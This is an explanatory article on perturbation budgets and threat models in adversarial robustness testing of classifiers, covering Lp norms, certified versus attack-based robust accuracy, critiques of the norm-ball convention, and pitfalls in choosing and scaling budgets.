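# Perturbation budgets and input constraints in adversarial robustness testing: what a norm bound certifies and what it does not

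## What a perturbation budget is and how a robustness test uses it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns classifiers, models that take an input such as a photograph and output one label from a fixed list. A robustness test has to limit the alterations, because someone free to change every pixel could turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, a number written ε (epsilon) that caps the size of the change. The model passes on a photograph if it labels the original correctly and no change within the cap makes it output a wrong label.

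### A four-pixel example

Four pixels are enough to show every quantity involved, though real images have thousands. Suppose a camera on a production line takes a four-pixel grey image of each part, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a classifier labels the part "sound" or "cracked". The classifier is linear, meaning it multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

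score = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 1.5

A positive score gives the label "sound" and a negative one "cracked". One sound part produces the image (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6). The image's score is 0.9, so it is correctly labeled "sound".

Someone darkens the first pixel by 0.2, brightens the second by 0.1 and darkens the fourth by 0.2. The image becomes (0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.4), the score drops to −0.3, and the classifier labels a good part "cracked". The perturbation is the altered image minus the original, (−0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.2). Whether the altered image counts against the model depends on the size of the perturbation. There are four common ways to measure that size, known as Lp norms.

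| Norm | What it measures | For (−0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed entries | 3 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| L2 | straight-line length | √(0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.3 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.2 |

A budget of 0.25 must specify both the norm and the units. This perturbation is within an L-infinity budget of 0.25 but exceeds an L2 or L1 budget of the same number. An L-infinity size of 0.2 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale is 51 on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use.

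The norm ball is the set of all inputs within the budget of a given original. It is round only under L2. Under L-infinity it is a box, because each pixel may change by up to ε regardless of the others. The admissible set is every altered input that the test allows. In the simplest tests it is the norm ball, minus any images with pixel values below 0 or above 1. Other tests add rules about what counts as a valid input, or drop the norm altogether. An adversarial example is an admissible input on which the model gives the wrong answer.

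Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly on every admissible alteration. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it in terms of the smallest perturbation δ* that causes an error on each input:

robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs with ‖δ*‖ₚ > ε

An input that the model gets wrong without any perturbation counts as a failure at every budget. At ε = 0 the formula gives the ordinary accuracy, and as ε grows this accuracy can only fall or stay level. The robustness curve is the plot of this accuracy against ε.

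### How the fixed budget became a benchmark

People were already beating spam filters in 2004 by adding innocent words to their messages, but the interest in tiny changes came later, from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a correctly labelled image, picked a wrong label, and used an optimisation program to search for the smallest L2 change that would produce it. They measured the size of the change instead of limiting it with a budget, and it was very small for every image they tried. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise some sixteen times larger left the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label. Accuracy under random noise was therefore a very poor guide to accuracy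 in the worst case.

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) instead fixed the size of the perturbation first and then counted the errors. They capped the L-infinity norm because an ordinary image file stores 8 bits per pixel and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes below that precision. Changing each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step such a file can hold, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a photo-recognition network, gave to an image.

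Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the fixed set part of the definition of the problem. They attach a set S of allowed perturbations to each input, and the goal of training becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters and L is the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The inner maximization finds the allowed perturbation of each input that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization finds the parameters that give the lowest loss under those perturbations. The paper reports results at one L-infinity budget for each dataset and invites the public to attack its networks. It also describes richer notions of similarity between images as an important direction for later work.

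Testing with a single budget became common. By July 2018, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, attributed the same "standard rules" to well over fifty papers, under which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may add any perturbation with an Lp norm up to ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found that 12 of 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences gave results for only one budget.

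### Attacks and certificates

Robust accuracy is defined over every point in every ball, which is too many points to test individually. Testers have two ways around this, one of which can overestimate robust accuracy and the other underestimate it.

An attack is a program that searches the admissible set for an input the model gets wrong. Finding one shows that the model is not robust at that test input. If the search finds none, either the model is robust there or the search was too weak, and Scionis and colleagues point out that which of these is true can't be told from the score alone. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

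A certificate is a proof that the model's prediction stays the same everywhere in a stated set around one input. When the set is a norm ball, its radius is called the certified radius. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the condition that the model ranks the correct label first under every perturbation up to that size. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly and that have a certificate at the stated budget. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a coarse method of proof can fail on an input that is in fact robust. Certified accuracy holds against any attacker who stays within the norm bound, whereas accuracy under attack, according to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), is a guarantee only against the fixed set of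 attacks tried. Some papers instead report robust error, which is 100% minus robust accuracy, so the upper and lower bounds are reversed. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) accordingly describes attacks as giving lower bounds on the error, possibly far too low, and certified training as giving upper bounds.

For a linear classifier, both kinds of evidence are easy to check by hand. The sound part had a score of 0.9, so a perturbation has to lower the score by more than 0.9 to change the label. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the worst perturbation shifts every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε × (4 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 9ε. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, is at an L-infinity distance of 0.9 / 9 = 0.1. At a budget of 0.09, the score cannot fall below 0.09, so this calculation is a certificate that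 no perturbation within the budget changes the label. At a budget of 0.11, the image (0.39, 0.51, 0.19, 0.49) is a successful attack because its score is −0.09.

The general rule is that the distance to the boundary equals the score, ignoring its sign, divided by the dual norm of the weights:

$$\text{distance}_p = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

Here w is the list of weights and b is the constant, −1.5 in the example. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual. Risse and colleagues prove the rule in two steps. First, Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products, shows that a perturbation of Lp size r can move the score by at most r‖w‖_q, so no perturbation smaller than the stated distance can reach the boundary. Then they construct a perturbation of exactly that size that reaches it. The first step is a certificate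 and the second is an attack, and for a linear model both give the same distance. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same formula geometrically, by growing a ball around the input until it touches the boundary.

| Budget in | Dual norm of (4, −2, 2, 1) | Distance to the boundary | Cheapest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1 = 9 | 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1) |
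| L2 | L2 = 5 | 0.18 | (−0.144, 0.072, −0.072, −0.036) |
| L1 | L-infinity = 4 | 0.225 | (−0.225, 0, 0, 0) |

L0 falls outside the formula, but here one pixel is enough: turning the first pixel black lowers the score by 2.

The same arithmetic explains why inputs with many entries are so fragile. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that if an input has n entries and the average size of a weight is m, an L-infinity perturbation of ε can move the score by εmn. The possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in images of 784 pixels, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a linear model, their attack finds the worst perturbation within the budget, so 1% is the model's exact robust accuracy rather than an estimate.

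A less careful attack and a coarser certificate can leave a gap between their results. For example, suppose the parts classifier is tested on five images with an L-infinity budget of 0.11, and no pixel is close enough to 0 or 1 for the range to matter. The margin in the table is the score, counted as positive when the label is correct, and image C is the part from before. The attack tries 1,000 random perturbations from the box. The certificate can handle only L2 balls, so it has to cover the smallest L2 ball that contains the whole box. The corners of the box are √4 × 0.11 = 0.22 from its centre, so the certificate must cover a radius of 0.22.

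| Image | Margin | L-infinity distance | Random attack | Truth | L2 certificate at 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.70 | 0.300 | no error found | robust | yes (distance 0.54) |
| B | 1.05 | 0.117 | no error found | robust | no (distance 0.21) |
| C | 0.90 | 0.100 | probably no error found | not robust | no (distance 0.18) |
| D | 0.45 | 0.050 | error found | not robust | no (distance 0.09) |
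| E | −0.30 | – | already wrong | not robust | no |
| Share passing | | | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Image C has adversarial examples, but they fill only a tiny corner of the box. About one random draw in 13,700 lands there, so 1,000 draws miss them about 93% of the time. Image B is robust, but the certificate fails because the round ball includes a good deal of space outside the box.

Neural networks have no such simple formula for the distance, so the "Truth" column is usually missing and the reader has to rely on the columns on either side. The attack figure can vary considerably with the attack used. Mądry and colleagues tested one MNIST network at one budget and recorded 95.6% accuracy against a single-step attack, 93.2% against a 40-step attack, and 89.3% against a 100-step attack restarted 20 times. Even 89.3% is only an upper bound. Gilmer and colleagues describe reported robustness scores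 as potentially loose bounds "in the wrong direction". Re-testing supports this description, since by 2018 three papers had shown that a combined 18 published defences were less robust than first reported.

### The containment test

Even an exact figure for robust accuracy only measures performance against the set of perturbations the tester chose. The figure holds against a real attacker only if everything that attacker can do lies inside that set (the containment test).

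The parts classifier has a valid certificate for image C at an L-infinity budget of 0.09. If someone sticks tape over one corner of the lens, the first pixel changes by 0.5 to 0, and the label flips. The certificate is still valid, but it doesn't protect against the tape because it only covers changes of up to 0.09 per pixel.

Two budgets with the same number can allow different changes if they use different norms. Image C lies 0.18 from the boundary in L2, so an L2 certificate at 0.15 is correct. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.15 can still lower the score by 1.35, enough to change the classification, because the corners of the L-infinity box lie 0.3 from the centre, well outside the certified ball. In n dimensions, the corners for a budget of ε lie ε√n from the centre, so the mismatch grows with the number of dimensions. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network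 Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of models that flag malicious network traffic, compares accuracy under L-infinity attacks at 0.05 and 0.15 with certified accuracy at the same numbers in L2. Accuracy under attack was higher in every comparison, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. The study calls this a consistency check, not proof that the certificate covers the full L-infinity set. The two figures also have different denominators, since accuracy under attack excludes inputs the model misclassified before the attack.

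Real attackers often don't keep their changes within the norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or re-film it from a television screen, and viewers tolerate this because they can still see the fight. Cropping moves nearly every pixel, so the altered video is far from the original in any Lp norm, and a filter with perfect robust accuracy at a small ε could still miss it.

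The test also sets the starting inputs. Robust accuracy is an average over inputs drawn at random. In the table above it was 40% because three of the five images failed, but an attacker who can choose which image to alter needs only one that fails. A spammer who composes an image from scratch has no original, so the distance from it is undefined.

The tested set can also include inputs that no attacker could produce, such as a network record with a negative duration. An adversarial example found among these inputs is not evidence of danger. To apply the test, someone has to write down what the attacker wants and knows, where the attacker starts, and which changes the attacker can make. This statement is the threat model, and the admissible set should follow from it.

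## Deciding what the attacker is allowed to change

The threat model has to come before the norm and the budget, because it determines what they represent. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defence, even in research with no security purpose. Without one, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. The defender can dismiss any successful attack as outside the rules, and the attacker can claim success by replacing the whole image.

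### What the threat model has to state

The parts camera from the previous section gives a simple case. Suppose a supplier wants cracked parts to pass inspection.

The supplier wants only to get cracked parts labeled "sound". Image C, a sound part whose label a small change flipped to "cracked", counts as a failure in a norm-ball test but does not help this supplier. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Counting errors in both directions can badly misstate the danger. If an attack on 50 malicious and 50 harmless files fools a detector only on 40 of the harmless ones, robust accuracy is 60% even though no malware gets through.

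The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, full knowledge of the model and its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except a replaceable key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, in which the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model.

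Many real attackers have less access than that. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system that gives outsiders the access a white-box attack needs, and the figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model itself was not required. More than a third (36.5%) allowed outsiders no queries. Of the 11 published black-box attacks in the comparison, 8 needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents reported. The percentages are rough because the respondents volunteered and a quarter of them skipped at least one question about access.

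Assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the model is still the cautious choice for a safety claim, because a model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box attacker who is allowed the same changes. But this assumption is a poor basis for estimating how likely an attack is.

The starting point is the supplier's choice too: out of a whole crate of cracked parts, the supplier can submit the most promising one.

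Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who commits to a method first gives the defender an advantage, because the method produces a fixed distribution of inputs that the defender can collect and train on. Norm-ball tests usually assume that the defender fixes the model first and the attacker then studies it. With email spam, both sides keep adapting. Weaknesses that are tolerable in a spam filter that its operator retrains every night would be unacceptable in a door lock whose software never changes.

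Finally, the altered input must still serve the attacker's purpose. The supplier's part, for example, must still look like a part to anyone standing by the conveyor belt.

### Five kinds of permitted change

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks into five "action spaces", according to where the attacker starts and what the altered input must preserve.

| Action space | Starting point | What the input must preserve | Case |
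|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | given | a person cannot tell it from the original | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | given | the content of that particular original | pirated boxing stream |
| Non-suspicious input | free | the appearance of a real input | disguise worn past a camera and guards |
| Content-constrained input | free | some payload | spam, malware |
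| Unconstrained input | free | nothing | unlocking a stolen phone |

The boxing pirate from the previous section has to keep that match watchable, but the viewers are on the pirate's side and tolerate large visible changes. Someone who posts compromising pictures of a person to harass them must similarly keep the victim recognisable, but the people who see those pictures are bystanders.

A non-suspicious input has to get past an observer who is trying to stop the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a group of people whose faces are on a ban list and who want to get any one member into a building. Guards don't know the banned faces, but they check that every visitor's face is visible and that nobody behaves oddly. The group can choose any member and any disguise that looks like a real face. Without the guards, the same attack would be unconstrained.

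Spammers and malware authors can write their input from scratch, as long as the advertisement is readable or the program still does its damage. A thief with a stolen phone can hold any object they can build in front of its face-recognition camera, because nobody is there to find it suspicious.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need an indistinguishable perturbation and found no compelling example. A subtle change often helps the attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't manage one can usually try a more obvious change or start from a different input.

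### The case against the standard rules

They also complained more broadly that papers on defences had mostly studied games with no connection to any specific security problem. They examined the scenarios those papers gave as motivation and asked whether a real attacker would bother with such an attack. Someone who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it. A driver avoiding traffic cameras can buy a spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate, which also defeats human reviewers. If a forger makes a cash machine misread a cheque, the mismatch will draw the attention of a bank teller who looks at the image.

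Even if the attacker's changes had to be invisible, that would not justify using an Lp norm to limit them. Shifting an image of black text on a white background sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but it turns some black pixels white, so the L-infinity size of the change is 1, the largest possible. Two images at the same L2 distance from an original can also look very different, one almost identical to the original and the other badly damaged.

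In their critique, Gilmer and colleagues attacked the MNIST digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which had resisted many attempts to break it at its stated L-infinity budget of 0.3. The attack changed only background pixels more than two steps from the pen strokes. The digits stayed readable, but accuracy fell to 0%. In a second attack, Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across each image. This required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six queries to cause an error.

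An attacker may not need to change anything. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs and waits for the model to make a mistake. Many defences raise the error rate on these inputs, which makes this attack easier.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagrees with part of this argument in the same paper. For security, Goodfellow holds, the overall volume of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and reuse them against other models. The right trade between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack then depends on how often an attacker is present. If a defence changes ordinary accuracy from a₀ to a₁ and accuracy under attack from r₀ to r₁, it pays off when the share p of inputs that come from attackers satisfies

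$$p > \frac{a_0 - a_1}{(a_0 - a_1) + (r_1 - r_0)}$$

For example, a defence that lowers ordinary accuracy from 95% to 90% and raises accuracy under attack from 5% to 45% improves overall accuracy once attackers send more than 5/45, or about 11%, of the inputs. For one real defence, the paper reproduces a break-even point of 7.1%. That figure uses accuracy under a ten-step attack, which is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest allowed attack, so the true break-even point could be higher.

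### The case for the norm ball

People who defend the norm ball mostly accept that it is unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues call it "highly limited", and Goodfellow and colleagues intended it as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Its main advantage is that anyone can check whether an attack stayed within the budget. If a defence claims robustness at an L2 budget of 1.5, an attack that needs 1.6 does not disprove the claim. This lets different teams compare results.

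The ball also reduces labeling work. If changes below some size never alter what a picture shows, every image in the ball has the same correct label as the original, so nobody has to label the altered images by hand.

Defining the set of allowed inputs exactly also makes certificates possible. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, stress that a certificate holds whatever method the attacker uses within the budget. There is no comparable proof for "any video that fans would still watch", because nobody has defined that set mathematically.

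Worst-case search is also useful where no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails, but a deliberate search might find the fault.

Recent experience has strengthened the case for studying a simple, exact problem. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare the norm-ball problem with research on language models, where attackers may type anything and researchers disagree about what counts as a harmful answer. They describe the norm ball as a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for robustness and note that the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They argue that a field that can't solve a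 carefully defined problem has little hope of solving a vaguer one.

### Does failing the easy case predict failing the harder ones?

Carlini and colleagues put the inference most directly. Robustness in the norm ball does not imply robustness against realistic attackers, but a lack of it "almost certainly" implies a lack of robustness against them. Write B for the norm ball around an input and R for everything a real attacker can turn that input into. Then

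$$B \subseteq R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{robust accuracy over } R \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy over } B$$

because any error inside B is also inside R. The pirate satisfies this condition. Someone who can crop and re-film a video can also change each pixel by 1/255, so a copyright filter that fails at that budget has a weakness the pirate could use.

The inference fails when B contains inputs that the attacker can't produce. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) attacked a detector of botnet traffic, the network activity of hijacked computers. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the input to raise the model's loss while keeping it inside the ball. None of the resulting records obeyed the basic rules of network data, such as that total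 bytes equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection.

The inference can also fail when the attacker could produce the bad input but would find it too hard to discover. The adversarial examples in image C's box were so rare that an attacker guessing at random has less than a 1% chance of hitting one in 100 queries. An error may also be easy to find but help nobody, as in the supplier's case.

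A more hopeful version of the argument is that training a model to resist unrealistic attacks will also help against realistic ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this in three fields by training models on unrealistic adversarial examples that take little compute to generate, then measuring accuracy under an attack that produces valid traffic, natural sentences or working malware.

| Task | No added training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
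|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris dataset) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

PGD generated the unrealistic examples for botnet traffic and malware, while swapping characters inside words generated those for the reviews. In the botnet data, the realistic and unrealistic attacks pushed inputs in nearly the same direction. Their average cosine similarity was 0.88, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Both attacks relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. For malware, the similarity was only 0.39, and the realistic attack moved files much further than the unrealistic one. Using four times as many unrealistic examples made no difference for malware.

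PGD is still attractive because it took 0.002 seconds per malware example, while the realistic attack took 45 seconds. The botnet result shows that the faster method can work, though the 100% figure is accuracy against one attack in one setting. A tester can use a small sample of realistic attacks to measure whether it works in a new field.

### What real attackers do

For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning system to detect phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest,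 the researchers found simple tricks that had been known for decades.

This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample consisted of pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so it would have excluded any page that an optimised attack had caused the detector to confidently classify as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

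Their other cases concern the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team used 320 queries and submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually count queries, which would make the slower team look more efficient, but a criminal may prefer to finish sooner. In another case, Facebook's spam detection has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past all of them, so causing an error in one model is not enough.

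Later studies of phishing also describe changes that no small norm ball would contain. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) shows a fake Facebook login page with the logo in capitals and a different typeface. For *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected ten months of messages that had passed every security layer at five companies and that recipients then reported. To analyse these messages, they had to build a tool that overcomes cloaking, which hides a malicious page from automated scanners without altering the page the victim sees.

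*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade network monitoring. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, which is therefore not an independent finding.

A norm ball limits which inputs attackers may submit, not how they search for them, so their lack of gradients is not an argument against using one. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes, keeps the best and repeats, without using gradients. Such an attacker could still find an adversarial example inside a norm ball. The stronger objection is that attackers make large, visible changes, write new inputs, or bypass the model.

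### Choosing how to use the norm ball

The tester can settle the matter in four steps.

1. Write down who gains from which error. If nobody does but rare failures would still be costly, the ball can serve as a diagnostic, a way to find weaknesses without claiming to describe an attacker.
2. Look for a cheaper route to the same goal, such as knocking over the sign. If there is one, a better score in the ball will not stop the attacker.
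3. Check whether the attacker has to start from an existing input and, if so, who chooses it. Without an original the ball is irrelevant, and if the attacker chooses, an average over random inputs will understate the risk.
4. Compare the ball with the set of changes the attacker can make, using the table below.

| The ball compared with the attacker's options | What a proven pass establishes | What a failure establishes | Use |
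|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same set (a thief can falsify any 3 of 40 meter readings, which is an L0 budget of 3) | these changes will not work | the thief has a way in, if able to find it | fair model |
| Much smaller (the boxing pirate) | only that the smallest changes will not work | the pirate has a way in, if able to find it | diagnostic |
| Partly overlapping (network records) | only that the shared changes will not work | a weakness, which is usable only if the altered record is valid | diagnostic |
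| No original, or no useful change inside the ball (the stolen phone) | nothing about the attacker | nothing about the attacker | irrelevant |

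## Choosing the norm and the size of the budget

A tester who uses a norm ball has to choose the norm and the size of the budget. Most published tests on images take both from the conventions for two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Networks usually receive ImageNet photographs at 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet image at that size is a list of 150,528.

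| Customary budget | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 3.0 | – |

These numbers assume pixel values from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one level, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The budgets in the L1 column are the least settled. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet.

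### What each norm allows in an image

Under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an attacker can change every pixel value by up to eight levels, which looks like faint grain over the whole image, but cannot turn even one white pixel black.

An L0 budget limits how many entries can change but lets each one change by any amount, up to the full range from black to white. The tester has to say whether they are counting pixels or colour values, because recolouring one pixel can change three values.

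L1 limits the total change. A budget of about 12 is enough to change twelve values from 0 to 1, or to shift all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one level each. L2 limits the sum of the squared changes, called the energy, so doubling a change quadruples its energy.

| CIFAR-10 budget | Largest change to one value | Largest change to all values at once | Values that can change by 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
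| L-infinity 8/255 | 8 levels | 8 levels | 3,072 |
| L2 0.5 | 127 levels | 2.3 levels | 254 |
| L1 12 | 255 levels | 1.0 level | 382 |

None of the three balls contains another, so passing a test in one doesn't guarantee passing in the others. Scionis and colleagues warn that a model robust to dense changes (L2 and L-infinity) may be much weaker against sparse ones (L0 and L1), which the available benchmarks don't cover. The norm should therefore be chosen to match how the attacker's changes are spread, not because it is popular, as L-infinity is.

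### Where 8/255 came from

Goodfellow and colleagues justified a limit of about one intensity level by noting that an image file discards anything finer. Their argument does not support a budget eight times as large. Mądry and colleagues used eight levels for their CIFAR-10 networks in 2017, and later work largely kept that number, which at least makes results comparable.

The usual defence of 8/255 is that people can't see the change, or that it never alters what they think the picture shows. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes the second assumption as part of the standard benchmarks and disputes it. Support for the first is often informal. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of models that read marked ballots, calls perturbations imperceptible up to 8/255 and noticeable from 16/255, based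 on a figure of examples. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, uses 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 and avoids calling any of them imperceptible.

Customary budgets also vary between subfields. *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization* (Xu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) is about perturbations that people could add to their photographs to stop an image generator from learning their faces. It lists earlier methods with budgets of 32/255, 0.1 (about 25.5/255) and 4/255. The largest is eight times the smallest, but the mixed units obscure this.

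The best reason to use 8/255 is to compare a model with others tested at 8/255. Even then, Scionis and colleagues call a single budget arbitrary, since the ranking of models can change with the budget.

### Converting between norms

Two inequalities link L2 to L-infinity for a perturbation δ with n entries:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The L2 size of a perturbation with n entries is at least its L-infinity size and at most √n times its L-infinity size. Both bounds hold because the squared L2 size is a sum of n squares, which is at least its largest term and at most n times that term. The L2 size equals the lower bound when only one entry changes, and the upper bound when all entries change by the same amount. The same reasoning without the squares shows that the L1 size is at most n times the L-infinity size.

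By the right-hand inequality, an L-infinity ball of size ε fits inside an L2 ball only if the L2 radius is at least ε√n. The largest L-infinity ball inside an L2 ball of radius r therefore has size r/√n.

| | √n | L2 radius that covers the customary L-infinity budget | L-infinity ball inside the customary L2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 1.74 (for 8/255) | 2.3/255 (for 0.5) |
| ImageNet | 388 | 6.09 (for 4/255) | 2.0/255 (for 3.0) |

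A certificate at L2 radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 therefore covers an attacker who shifts every value by two levels, but not one who shifts every value by three, let alone eight.

On ImageNet, an L2 radius of 1 spread evenly over all 150,528 values lets each one change by 1/388, or 0.66 of a level. Image files record only whole levels, and changing every value by one level has an L2 length of 1.52, so the certificate doesn't cover it. The certificate does cover one-level changes to about 65,000 values, or a change of any size to one value. How much protection that gives depends on which of these changes the attacker wants to make.

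The L2 norm of a perturbation also grows with the number of pixels. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels across by repeating each pixel in a 7-by-7 block repeats every change 49 times, which multiplies the L2 norm by √49 = 7. A perturbation of 0.5 becomes one of 3.5, though the picture looks the same. The customary L2 budgets of 0.5 for 32-pixel images and 3.0 for 224-pixel images are therefore much closer than they appear. Spread evenly, they change each pixel value by 2.3 and 2.0 levels on the 0–255 scale.

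### Scales and preprocessing

An L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale is 0.031 on the 0–1 scale. Most people notice when they confuse the two scales, because the results look absurd. A subtler error comes from normalisation, in which software subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation before the image enters the network. For the red values of ImageNet, the usual divisor is 0.229. Code that applies a budget of 8/255 after this step allows a change of only 8 × 0.229 = 1.8 levels in the original image, which makes the model look far more robust than it is. Some software rescales pixels to between −1 and 1, where 8/255 amounts to four levels. Shirian and colleagues avoid the problem by stating that all their limits apply to raw pixel values between 0 and 1.

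Resizing an image also changes the radius that an L2 certificate covers. Suppose a camera takes photographs 448 pixels across, and the software averages each 2-by-2 block to produce the 224-pixel input the network needs. The square of an average of four changes is at most a quarter of the sum of their squares, so averaging at least halves the L2 length of any perturbation. An L2 certificate of radius 1 at the network's input therefore guarantees radius 2 on the original photograph. An L-infinity radius carries over unchanged. An attack found at the small size also works on the large photograph if the attacker repeats each change over its block.

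Cropping removes part of a perturbation added to the full image. A common routine keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels of a 256-by-256 image, discarding 23% of it. Under an L0, L1 or L2 bound, changes to the discarded border use up the attacker's budget without affecting the network's input. A robustness claim should therefore specify the stage at which the perturbation is added, especially when the real attacker controls the photograph but does not directly change the network's input.

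Saving the image can erase the perturbation. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) stored 120,000 attack results as 8-bit images, and 7,370 (6.1%) were identical to the original. The search had found nothing useful in 328 of these cases, and rounding had removed the change in the other 7,042. They compared every stored file with its original and confirmed that no change exceeded 8/255.

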